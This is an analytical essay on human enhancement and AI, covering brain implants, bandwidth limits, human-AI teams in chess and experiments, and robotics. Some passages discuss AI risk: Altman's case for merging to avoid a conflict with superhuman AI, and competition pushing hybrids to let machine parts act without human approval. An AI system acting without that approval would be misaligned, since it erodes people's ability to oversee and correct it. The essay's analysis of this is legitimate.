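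A third group, the Cyborgists, want to become artilects by adding machine parts to their own brains. De Garis expected them to side with the Cosmists. A Cyborgist begins as a person with human goals, but de Garis thought a grain of advanced computing material could far exceed the capacity of a whole brain, so that almost all of the resulting mind would be machine. He imagines a mother who adds such a grain to her baby's brain, and argues that she has in effect killed the baby and replaced it with an artilect that looks human.

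The Cyborgists also make the war harder to predict. The Terrans need to distinguish acceptable people from future artilects, but a population with every degree of enhancement would have no clear dividing line. Someone with a hearing implant, a memory implant and a Cosmist brother would not clearly belong to either side. Hanson expected peace with uploads for much the same reasons that Bostrom later gave for expecting peace with enhanced people, but he added that violence is more common between groups that live apart. He therefore opposed banishing uploads to space or the sea. De Garis's forecast of war is most plausible where enhancement happens suddenly or in separate communities, as Bernal had feared.

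### When a change of goals is a loss

One reply to all of these warnings is that human values change every generation anyway. People in many countries now find slavery and public executions horrifying, though their ancestors accepted both, and few want to return to those ancestors' values. Every generation also leaves the world to people it does not control. Hanson answers the worry that uploads might seize power by asking what would happen if our children did so and refused to pay for our pensions.

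However, each generation of humans starts from almost the same place. A baby born today has nearly the same genes for fear, affection and hunger as a baby born in ancient Athens, which limits how much culture can change people before their children start again. Modified minds could pass on their modifications, so that each generation started where the last one stopped. The way human values have changed over the past few thousand years is therefore a poor guide to how values would change if generations no longer started over.

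Also, not every change is a loss. People who give up a belief because of a good argument can usually explain the change to someone who still holds it. Gandhi could only tell his earlier self that he took the twentieth pill because somebody paid him and he no longer minded. A reasonable test is whether the earlier mind, given the facts and enough time to think, would accept the reasons for the change. But this test fails when the reasons are too difficult for the earlier mind to follow. Humans might then be unable to tell whether a posthuman with strange values had learned something or lost something.

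The test does not work for selection either, because nobody has changed their mind and there are no reasons to examine. It makes more sense to ask how good the resulting lives are for those who live them. Bostrom's economy without consciousness is a loss by nearly any standard, since nobody is there to benefit. Hanson's hard-working copies are a harder case, because they value their lives and might find our attachment to leisure as strange as we find their indifference to deletion. Unaltered people would still have a more practical concern, because a society of contented copies could succeed by its own standards and still want the land and electricity that everyone else needed to live.

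## 1998 to 2026: brain implants and the plan to merge with AI

In 1998 a doctor put a radio transmitter almost an inch long into the left arm of Kevin Warwick, a British engineer. A computer in his building detected it as he walked through certain doorways, and opened doors and switched on lights for him. The transmitter had no connection to his nerves, so a card in his pocket could have done the same job. Still, Warwick (2016) recalls in *Homo Technologicus* that he soon regarded it as part of himself, which he says is common among people with implants.

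In Warwick's second experiment, in 2002, surgeons took two hours to put an array of 100 silicon spikes, each 1.5 millimetres long, into the median nerve of his arm. An electrode at the tip of each spike could record signals or send current into the nerve. Warwick used the array to drive a wheelchair and to control a robotic hand across the Atlantic, and pulses from the hand's fingertips gave him a sense of how hard it was gripping. An ultrasonic sensor gave him a crude version of a bat's hearing. His nervous system and his wife's also exchanged simple signals directly, a rudimentary form of the wired brains Bernal had imagined.

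The ultrasonic sense was a small but real enhancement, since unaltered people don't have it. But Warwick still did all his thinking with his own brain. He reserves the name *Homo technologicus* for beings whose nervous systems are linked to technology that takes them well beyond normal human performance. He excludes people with door-opening chips and patients whose brain implants treat an illness. But he adds that new software might be enough to turn a treatment into an enhancement. For example, a device that relieves depression by producing good feelings could be reprogrammed to produce them only in certain circumstances, and bad feelings in others.

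Warwick argues that *Homo technologicus* would not keep human values. Its brain would be part machine and connected to other brains, so its thoughts would have a different basis, and ordinary humans might not matter much to it. He says a human who objected to its plans would be like a cow that walks into a room full of people and moos. The people ignore the noise, remove the cow and soon have it killed.

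Warwick's comparison with cows is a fair warning that powerful beings needn't listen to weaker ones. But humans never lived as cows, whereas someone who received an implant at forty would already have human family, friends and a lifetime of human concerns. Warwick doesn't explain why extra memory or a new sense would remove those concerns.

### How an implant turns signals into commands

Neurons communicate by short electrical pulses, which a nearby electrode can pick up. When someone tries to move a finger, neurons in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, change how often they send these pulses, in a pattern that differs for each movement. Many paralysed people still produce these patterns because the damage lies between the brain and the muscles.

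Engineers first ask the user to attempt a series of known movements while the electrodes record brain activity. A program called a decoder learns which pattern of activity goes with which movement. It can then infer from new activity what the user is trying to do and send the result to a computer as a command.

*Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) describes a system that two paralysed people used to type on an ordinary keyboard layout. Each key corresponds to one finger and one of three movements, which The Brighter Side's *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type* lists as stretching the finger up, pressing it down and curling it into the palm. Ten fingers with three movements each give 30 combinations, enough for the alphabet, a space and some punctuation. A neural network estimates which characters the user intends, and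 a language model corrects likely mistakes by predicting each word from the previous four. The faster participant needed only 30 sentences to calibrate the system and reached 110 characters a minute, about 22 words, with 1.6 per cent of the words wrong.

Some of the text on the screen therefore comes from the machine. If the brain signals fit two letters equally well, the language model picks the one that makes the more likely word. The user can see the text and correct it, so the final message is still the user's.

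Neuralink, the company Elon Musk co-founded, puts its implant in the skull. A surgical robot then inserts 64 flexible threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the motor cortex. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), users start by trying to move a hand to control a cursor, but within minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want.

### Results by late 2026

Neuralink gave its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, a brain implant in January 2024. Some of the electrode threads later pulled out of his brain, and 80 to 85 per cent of his electrodes failed, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. In the second participant, about 400 of the 1,024 electrodes worked. The company then changed its methods and reported better signals in 18 of the next 20 people.

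Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, and trials in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the company had more than 30 participants by 25 November. That day, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that companies use to seek approval to sell a device. The participants will have ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles.

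Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so hitting one square in a grid of 900 conveys nearly ten bits. Able-bodied people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits per second, according to company figures reported by Tesla Mag. Several participants reached this range, though Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) says that several exceeded it. A participant called Nick exceeded 10 in his first week. Participants have also typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

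Speech implants are faster. They record brain activity during attempted speech and turn it into text or a synthetic voice. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that one person with ALS had reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the implant decoded 5.8 per cent of words incorrectly. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) points out that the company did not say what kind of test this was or how well the performance would last.

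University teams had already reached similar speeds. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026) compares the result with two studies from 2023. A Stanford team decoded 62 words a minute with 23.8 per cent of them wrong, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78 words a minute. Over three years, the best speed hardly changed, but errors with a vocabulary of the same size fell by about three quarters. These comparisons involve only one patient each. Evidence of everyday use comes from a University of California, Davis, patient with ALS, who used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months and produced more than 180,000 sentences.

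This is an enormous improvement for someone who previously had to pick out letters with their eyes. But healthy people speak at about twice Neuralink's 75 words a minute, and its best cursor control is only a little better than the average for a mouse. The implants restore part of what the participants had lost, so the participants are cyborgs but not enhanced humans in the sense the proposal requires.

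Merge Labs wants to make implants for everyone. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reports that the company raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital and others. Its founders include Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Mikhail Shapiro, a Caltech professor who develops ways to observe cells with ultrasound. An electrode detects only neurons near it, and pushing electrodes deeper risks damage and scarring. Ultrasound can pass through many centimetres of brain and show details about a tenth of a millimetre across, which is too coarse to distinguish single neurons. Merge Labs hopes to make neurons' activity easier to detect with ultrasound by adding proteins to them.

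Getting those proteins into an adult brain would presumably take gene therapy, and no existing therapy spreads widely enough. Co-founder Alex Blania expects the work to take many years. According to TechInformed, the company plans to "think in decades rather than years" and has given no date for clinical trials. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI describes a much more ambitious purpose, to bridge "biological and artificial intelligence", and expects AI to interpret a user's intentions from weak and noisy signals.

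Another founder, Sumner Norman, argues that restoring lost abilities and adding new ones lie on a continuum. This may be true of the equipment. But engineers restoring speech know that a brain can produce 150 words a minute, because most brains do, and they don't know whether it can produce ten times as many.

### How much a brain can send

In 1993 Vinge thought that a link carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims. He suggested that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, if surgeons could place an enormous web of electrodes precisely enough. In 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk forecast a similar progression for Neuralink, from 100 bits per second to a thousand, and perhaps to a megabit within five years.

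Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that the person at the other end could not keep up. They reviewed almost a century of measurements and concluded that human behaviour runs at roughly 10 bits per second. They count only differences that matter to the task, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder does not. An expert typist produces 120 words, or about 600 characters, a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, which gives

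$$2\ \text{words/s} \times 5\ \text{characters/word} \times 1\ \text{bit/character} = 10\ \text{bits/s}.$$

The same conversion lets the implants be compared with ordinary speech and typing, except for the cursor figure, because that comes from hitting unpredictable targets.

| Channel | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---:|
| Typing by attempted finger movements, 22 words a minute | 1.8 |
| Neuralink typing, 40 words a minute | 3.3 |
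| Neuralink speech, 75 words a minute | 6.3 |
| Neuralink cursor, best reported participant | just over 10 |
| Expert typist, 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Spoken presentation, 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Vinge's link for stroke victims | 100 |
| Vinge's optic-nerve link, and Musk's forecast for about 2029 | 1,000,000 |
| Capacity of one human optic nerve | up to 100,000,000 |

A link that carries one megabit per second would transmit about 77,000 times as much information as a speaker produces in the same time. To use its full capacity for one second, a person would need to have ready what would take about 21 hours to say.

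Musk would reply that fingers and mouths are the bottleneck and that thought is much faster. Zheng and Meister test this with a sport in which competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements. In one record-setting attempt, the competitor inspected it for about 5.5 seconds, taking in some 12 bits per second while making few demanding movements. If the hands were the bottleneck, inspection should be far faster than solving, but the two stages take about equally long.

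The figure of 10 bits per second is approximate. The same review lists estimates of 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, and 39 for speech across 17 languages. The estimates differ partly because researchers make different assumptions about how predictable language is. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that all these measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so thought that never reaches the muscles could be faster. But even if thought ran ten times faster than speech, it would use almost none of a megabit link's capacity.

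Companies still have good reasons to add electrodes. Brain signals are noisy, and a decoder may need a lot of data to recover a few bits reliably, just as a clear recording of someone saying "yes" takes up far more space than the word as text. *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs*, from the implant maker Paradromics, disputes the assumption that 10 bits per second captures everything that matters. The company's device has passed 200 bits per second in benchmark tests, so the hardware can carry more information than a speaker produces. The extra capacity is useful for accuracy, but it doesn't show that users would have more information to send.

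MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk wants more bandwidth between people and machines* (2023) gives a better example of what a faster link might add. A mugging victim can picture the attacker's face but needs a long time to describe it to a sketch artist. An implant that could read the picture directly would save most of that time. The gain would depend on how complete the picture is. Zheng and Meister argue that mental scenes feel much more detailed than they are, because we can usually look again at whatever we want to know about.

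Sending information into the brain faces a different obstacle. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom pointed out that the eyes already deliver data at a very high rate, so people don't need an implant to receive more. The slow part is making sense of the data, which uses most of the brain. To think much faster, a person would need machinery to do that work too. Bostrom called this machinery a "whole brain prosthesis" and said it was another name for artificial general intelligence, an AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

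Skills would also be hard to load into someone. As Jiang explains, a pianist's brain activity is adapted to one pair of hands, with their own strength, reach and habits of correcting mistakes. Copying that activity into someone else's brain would not make their hands match. Stimulation might speed up practice but would not replace it. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas would be easier to write into a brain.

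All this counts against Vinge's view that amplifying human intelligence is the easier route, at least for implants. A better connection to a computer helps greatly until it works about as well as a healthy body does, but people with healthy bodies can already use a powerful AI by typing.

### Merging to avoid a conflict

Musk and Altman want people to merge with AI partly because they fear what could happen otherwise. Zheng and Meister quote Musk as saying that Neuralink's purpose, from "a long-term existential standpoint", is to let people be symbiotic with AI, and that fingers are too slow for this. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman assumes that superhuman AI will arrive unless we destroy ourselves first. He argues that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He thinks a merger is "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put everyone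 on one team whose members care about one another.

Altman uses "merge" very broadly, for anything from putting electrodes in the brain to becoming close friends with a chatbot. He believed the merge had already begun, since phones were directing what people did and social media feeds were determining how they felt. He said he found it very hard to resist doing what the algorithms steered him toward. This example does little to recommend merging, because the person in it loses control to the machine as he gets closer to it.

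The argument also assumes that joining two parties gives them the same goals, but humans have fought one another throughout history despite being one species. If an AI had goals incompatible with human life, connecting it to a person's brain would not change those goals, and might give it a new way to influence the person. If engineers knew how to make the AI care about people, they could do so without the connection. Merging helps with the conflict only if the connection itself makes the AI's goals more human, and neither Musk nor Altman explains how it would.

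A weaker version is more plausible. People closely connected to AI might notice problems sooner, share in its benefits and keep enough influence to bargain with. But some people would refuse the operation or be unable to afford it, and some AIs would have no human attached. That would leave three groups instead of two, and the merged people would have their own reasons to compete with the others.

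In a 2015 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the sociologist Steve Fuller objects that Bostrom's account of the danger depends on a sharp line between humans and superintelligent machines. "Where are the cyborgs in this doomsday scenario?" he asks. Fuller thinks that being human has more to do with having a certain kind of mind than with having the body of *Homo sapiens*, so human minds might migrate into machines and share in whatever superintelligence becomes.

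Bostrom did consider cyborgs, but left them out of his main scenario because he doubted that implants would lead to superintelligence before AI did. The bandwidth figures mostly support him. Fuller is right that the line could blur if Bostrom is wrong about this. But Fuller also describes how people adapt their preferences to the world they expect, which is a reason to worry about the blurring. If people later approved of it, their approval would prove as little as it would after the radical enhancement that Agar rejects.

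Other critics say that a merger would replace people. In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that someone who replaced more and more of their brain tissue with AI components might cease to exist, even if the result behaved the same. That objection applies to Moravec's operation and to de Garis's Cyborgists, but not to an implant that leaves the brain intact. With such an implant the person survives but may come to contribute very little. If Bostrom's prosthesis did nearly all of a hybrid's thinking, its owner might remain part of the hybrid but no longer know what it was doing.

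### Whether the human part could stay in charge

Ten bits per second is enough to give orders, since ten bits can specify one of 1,024 plans. A taxi passenger gives an address in a few seconds, and the driver then makes thousands of small decisions that serve the passenger's goal. So a hybrid could in principle keep human goals even if the machine did almost all the thinking.

The harder part is understanding the plans well enough to choose. Suppose the machine part produces a million words of analysis in an hour. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 67 hours to read it. The machine could write a summary, but the person would then be relying on it to include anything they would have objected to. Someone who can't follow the machine's reasoning has to wait for the results to see its mistakes, and by then some can't be undone.

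Neuralink is already testing a simple hybrid of this kind. According to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*, a user can think "Hey Neuralink" to have Musk's AI system Grok carry out a task. The implant serves as a keyboard, so whether the user gets what they wanted depends on how well Grok understands and follows the request, as it would if they had typed it.

A closer connection could pick up more than requests. Jiang notes that an implant might detect a word someone considers but decides not to say, an action they prepare and then cancel, or a feeling they would never admit to. An AI that acted on such signals might serve a wish the person had rejected. Someone who feels like hitting a colleague usually has other wishes that stop them, and a machine that detected only the urge to hit would badly misunderstand the person. Jiang therefore argues that a decoded signal counts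 as a person's own expression only once they have recognised and approved it.

But a hybrid that checked every step with its human part could act only as fast as that part could decide, so a rival that let its machine part act without approval would be quicker. If speed won contracts or battles, hybrids would have a reason to ask for approval less often, first for trivial matters and later for important ones. Hanson described this kind of competition among uploads. It would reduce the influence of human goals without altering the human brain.

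### Treatments that changed what people wanted

The human part's wants might change too. The clearest evidence comes from drugs for Parkinson's disease, which kills neurons that produce dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to control movement and learn what is rewarding. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. These drugs help them move more easily, but some patients begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, often for the first time in their lives.

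In the DOMINION study, Weintraub and colleagues (2010) examined 3,090 patients at 46 centres in the United States and Canada. They found at least one of these four disorders in 17.1 per cent of patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9 per cent of the others. The study looked at each patient only once, so it could not show by itself that the drugs were responsible. Patients on agonists might have differed in other ways, although the association remained after the researchers adjusted for several such differences. A causal effect is still very likely, because the behaviour often fades when doctors reduce or stop the drug, and similar problems have appeared in people without Parkinson's who take agonists for restless legs.

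These drugs can cause an unintended urge to gamble because movement and reward depend on the same chemical. This fits Heylighen's picture of human wants as a shifting balance among many mechanisms. An implant or drug meant to improve concentration could have similar side effects. Still, about five in six patients on agonists had none of the disorders, and those who did had not become more intelligent. The study therefore supports the idea that altering the brain can change what a person wants, but not the idea that wants change because abilities grow.

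It is also unclear whether the patients' final goals changed. A patient who empties a savings account at a casino may still love their children and be horrified by what they have done. In that case the old goals survive alongside a craving that is now stronger. Other patients defend or hide the behaviour, and a spouse may be the first to report it.

Deep brain stimulation provides more direct evidence about implants, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, and a device in the chest sends regular pulses to the electrodes, which can greatly reduce the symptoms of Parkinson's. Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) interviewed 29 patients before the operation and again 18 to 24 months after it. Most could move much better, yet many had trouble with their marriages, their work or their sense of who they were. One said she felt like a machine and had lost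 her passion.

Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014) described a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had never cared much about music. Surgeons implanted electrodes near a part of his brain involved in reward. Some months later he heard Johnny Cash on the radio, and from then on he wanted to listen to nobody else. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

Ethicists have often cited reports like these as proof that stimulation changes personality. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) disagreed. They searched more than 1,500 articles and found very few that had collected evidence directly from patients. Most of the debate relied on speculation or a few individual cases. They did not conclude that the patients were wrong about themselves, and they asked for better studies.

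Their caution is justified, because several things change after the operation. Doctors usually lower the dose of dopamine drugs, which can make people apathetic, and the disease continues to progress. A marriage may also suffer when the patient no longer needs a partner who has been their nurse for ten years. A patient's unhappiness is therefore weak evidence that the current has altered their values. The Johnny Cash case avoids most of these problems, since the preference disappeared when the current stopped, but it is a single case and concerns only musical taste.

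Doctors can investigate such changes by lowering the dose or switching off the stimulator and asking the patient what they think now. This works because the patient can still reason without the treatment. A hybrid that did most of its thinking in its machine part could not be tested this way, because with the machine off, the remaining person might be unable to understand what the hybrid had been doing or say whether they approved of it.

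## 1998 to 2026: human and machine teams, robots, and AI working alone

People can work with a computer as a single system without an implant, as Licklider proposed in 1960. Amplified people can stay ahead of separate AI only if the person in such a team keeps adding something the machine lacks. Chess offers the longest record of whether this happens, because games have clear results and players have tried almost every combination of human and computer.

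### Chess

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The next year, in León, Spain, he played the grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a match where each player could check his moves for blunders on a PC. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the assisted match ended 3–3 because the computers removed his advantage in calculation. He described the match in the New York Review of Books in 2010.

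Vinge had suggested in *Technological Singularity* that tournaments for such teams could do as much for intelligence amplification as letting computers compete had done for chess programs. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) names the winners as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with ratings of 1685 and 1398. They ran four chess programs on three ordinary computers. Some of the grandmasters in the event had ratings about 1,000 points higher, and across a gap that wide the weaker player's expected score per game is

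$$\frac{1}{1+10^{1000/400}} \approx 0.003,$$

or about one point in 300 games. Kasparov put their success down to skill at "coaching" the computers to look deeply into the right positions. He also reports that the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

The teams' lead over engines may have been smaller than this suggests. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later, stronger program to grade moves from freestyle events held from 2005 to 2008 and from games between engines in the same years. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the program's first choice, but their average error was slightly larger than the engines'. One possible reason is that teams found the best move more often but made larger mistakes when they missed it.

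By 2017 an engine playing alone could win a freestyle tournament in which the best human team came third. People had a better chance in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program. Jon Edwards won its 32nd world championship, and in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* he describes how hard it had become to win. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards needed a margin of only two, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. The other came when an opponent withdrew, according to a commenter in the online discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*. Strong events now regularly end with every game drawn.

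Edwards still thought a person could contribute. In one game of the final he manoeuvred for nearly 40 moves to make his opponent advance a pawn, a plan too long for the engines to calculate, but the game was drawn. Draws make the human contribution hard to measure, because the game will be drawn whether both players add a little or neither adds anything. Another commenter proposed a better test, in which Edwards and his equipment would play against an unmodified engine operated by a novice.

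The essay *Cyborg periods* generalises from cases like this. Each field starts in a human period. It may then enter a "cyborg period", when people working with AI outperform both people and AI working alone, and later an AI period, when the human contribution is negligible or harmful. The "cyborgs" here need no artificial parts. Some fields may skip the cyborg period or never reach the AI period. In chess, the cyborg period lasted between one and two decades, and human help still improved a machine's play for years after a machine had beaten the world champion.

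### Teams outside chess

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. The differences are given as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

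The average combines gains and losses. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the team outperformed the people by 0.46, but when the AI did better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. Both patterns appeared in one experiment. When sorting pictures of birds, people got 81 per cent right, the AI 73 and the team 90. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55, 73 and 69 per cent. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI.

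A condition from Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, makes this easier to see. Suppose that a team always keeps an answer on which its two members agree. It can then beat the AI only if the human rescues more of the AI's wrong answers than he or she spoils of its right ones. Take an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time and a person who is right 60 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors. In 100 cases, the person alone is right in

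$$100 \times 0.6 \times 0.1 = 6,$$

and the AI alone is right in

$$100 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 = 36.$$

If the person corrects all six of the AI's mistakes but wrongly insists on their own answer in seven of the other 36 cases, the team does worse than the AI alone. As the AI improves, it leaves fewer mistakes for the person to correct. In their clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found what they call a "dominance trap", in which people facing a much stronger algorithm may stop correcting it.

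Teams did better at making things than at choosing between options. On tasks such as writing or producing images, they showed an average gain of 0.19 over the better partner working alone, though with only 34 comparisons this could have been chance. A person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine detail to the machine, whereas in most decision experiments both partners did the whole task and then had to settle their disagreements.

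These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that they predate today's leading language models and mostly tested systems that sort things into categories. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they fell short of the better partner by 0.35. The uncertainty ranges of the old and new shortfalls overlap a good deal, so the shortfall has not clearly grown, but better AI has not eliminated it either. Teams did better when the work was divided into separate parts, but the studies weren't designed to test that, so something else about those tasks may explain it.

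People can also misjudge whether a machine is helping them. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software they knew well. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. Those tools are long out of date, but newer ones will not necessarily make people better at judging the benefit.

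Some teams do beat both partners. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order after seeing advice from a language model, which had itself seen the output of a conventional planning algorithm. Averaged over three versions of the task, they scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of two smaller teams, which paired the algorithm with either a person or the language model, so people were still contributing something in 2026.

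*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measured how much this kind of human contribution might help in judging material relevant to AI safety. The AI was right on 65.3 per cent of 3,957 items. Committees of people working without its help were right on another 12.7 per cent that it got wrong, so always choosing correctly between the two would have given 78 per cent accuracy. Human judgement therefore added information that the AI lacked, but none of the methods the researchers tried could consistently choose the right answer. Raters who had AI assistance corrected fewer of the model's errors.

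### Moravec's timetable for robots

Moravec had expected robots, and not assisted humans, to fill the time before superhuman minds. He revised his 1988 estimate of the brain's computing power in Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*. He kept the figure of a billion instructions per second for the retina, but now multiplied it by the brain's full size advantage of about 100,000 instead of the earlier compromise of 10,000:

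$$10^9 \times 10^5 = 10^{14} \text{ instructions per second.}$$

In "When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?" (1998), Hans Moravec expected cheap machines to have the processing power of a human brain in the 2020s. His main historical claim was that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get faster hardware. A computer running a million instructions per second could track a white line, and one running a hundred million could keep a vehicle on a road.

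This view had once been unpopular. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that in the early 1970s his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence. McCarthy joked that the field instead needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec was then programming a computer to see in depth, and could tell that it was far too slow even for that.

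From such figures he derived four generations of general-purpose robot, each with about the computing power of a particular animal's brain.

| Expected by | Comparable animal | Instructions per second | New ability |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 2010 | Lizard | a few billion | Simple chores, following fixed programs |
| 2020 | Mouse | 100 billion | Learning from success and failure |
| 2030 | Monkey | a few trillion | Rehearsing a task in a simulated world |
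| 2040 | Human | 100 trillion | Reasoning |

Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*, published in Scientific American, lists vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage as chores for robots with the intelligence of a lizard. He thought robots lacked a brain rather than a capable body, since industrial arms could already move well enough for manual work.

His hardware forecast was good. In 2022 a graphics card for gamers cost about $1,600 and carried out some $8 \times 10^{13}$ arithmetic operations a second. These operations are not quite the same as his instructions, but the card's speed was close to his figure for a human brain, and it went on sale in the decade he had named. If computing power were all that mattered, a household robot with human-level intelligence could have followed soon after.

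### Robots at work

The robot most people are likely to meet is a driverless car. Waymo's driverless taxis were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Millions of people drive for a living, and Waymo found that its cars do the job more safely than comparable human drivers, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles.

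The same cars could still fail in ways a new driver would not. On 11 November California barred them from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops reported that one still had no fix. A person who sees police cars blocking a road understands what the officers want, but a driverless car has to have learned it, and such scenes are rare in records of ordinary driving.

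Driving also avoids the hardest part of a robot's work, which is handling objects. Humanoid robots have to do this, and their results have been much more modest. In November 2025 the robot maker Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts during an 11-month trial at BMW's factory in South Carolina. This took about 1,250 hours of running time, or about 50 seconds a part. The robots took the parts from a rack and placed them for welding, so they handled the same few shapes in the same place every day.

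In October 2025, Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tested 1X's humanoid home robot, NEO. It took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, with a person in a virtual-reality headset steering it from elsewhere. A robot controlled this way is closer to Bernal's remote-controlled limbs than to Moravec's thinking machines. By Moravec's timetable, robots in 2025 should have been between a mouse and a monkey in intelligence and learning household tasks from experience.

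### Why hands proved harder than proofs

Computers' abilities were uneven from the start. *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) describes how computers of the 1950s did the calculations of thousands of clerks, while the first reasoning and game-playing programs were about as good as one human beginner. In the 1960s, computers with cameras and mechanical arms needed hours to find and move a few white blocks on a black table, and they were unreliable and far worse at it than a toddler.

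Moravec had given an evolutionary explanation in *Mind Children*. Animals have been seeing, grasping and keeping their balance for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended not to leave descendants. Abstract reasoning is very recent. We find it hard because we are poor at it, so a computer doesn't need much to match us. Picking up a cup feels easy because a large part of the brain does the work without our noticing.

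In the 1998 paper, Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and computer ability as water slowly rising over it. Arithmetic lay in the flooded lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social skill among the peaks. Computers have gained these abilities in roughly that order, except that they mastered conversation sooner than he expected. Yet his timetable for robots reverses the order, giving them the skills of a lizard first and reasoning only in the fourth generation. He was describing how to build a complete robot, and seems to have assumed that reasoning would be most useful inside one.

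Evolution's head start is only part of the explanation, because language models had no evolutionary history either, yet they learned to write from an enormous store of text that people had already produced. There is no comparable record of how hard to squeeze a wet glass, and a video of someone washing up does not record the forces in their fingers. Robots can practise in simulation, but simulated cloth, liquid and friction differ from the real kind. Real attempts cannot be sped up, and a failed one may break the glass.

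A computer can also check a chess move or a step in a proof in a fraction of a second, so a program can try a million bad ideas to find one good one. A household robot, however, must get nearly every attempt right. If it handles 300 objects a day and succeeds with 99 per cent of them, it drops or misplaces three, and few people would accept that. These obstacles do not look permanent, and AI systems that can design experiments may help engineers remove them, but for now the most advanced AI systems have no bodies.

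### AI without a body

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs of a statement known as VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in a post titled *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. It had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the most famous problem in computer science. It concerns two quantities that anyone can calculate from a square table of numbers. To form either, choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply the chosen entries together, and do this for every possible choice. Adding up all the products gives the permanent. For the determinant, half of the products are subtracted instead:

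$$\operatorname{per}\begin{pmatrix} a & b\\ c & d\end{pmatrix} = ad+bc, \qquad \det\begin{pmatrix} a & b\\ c & d\end{pmatrix} = ad-bc.$$

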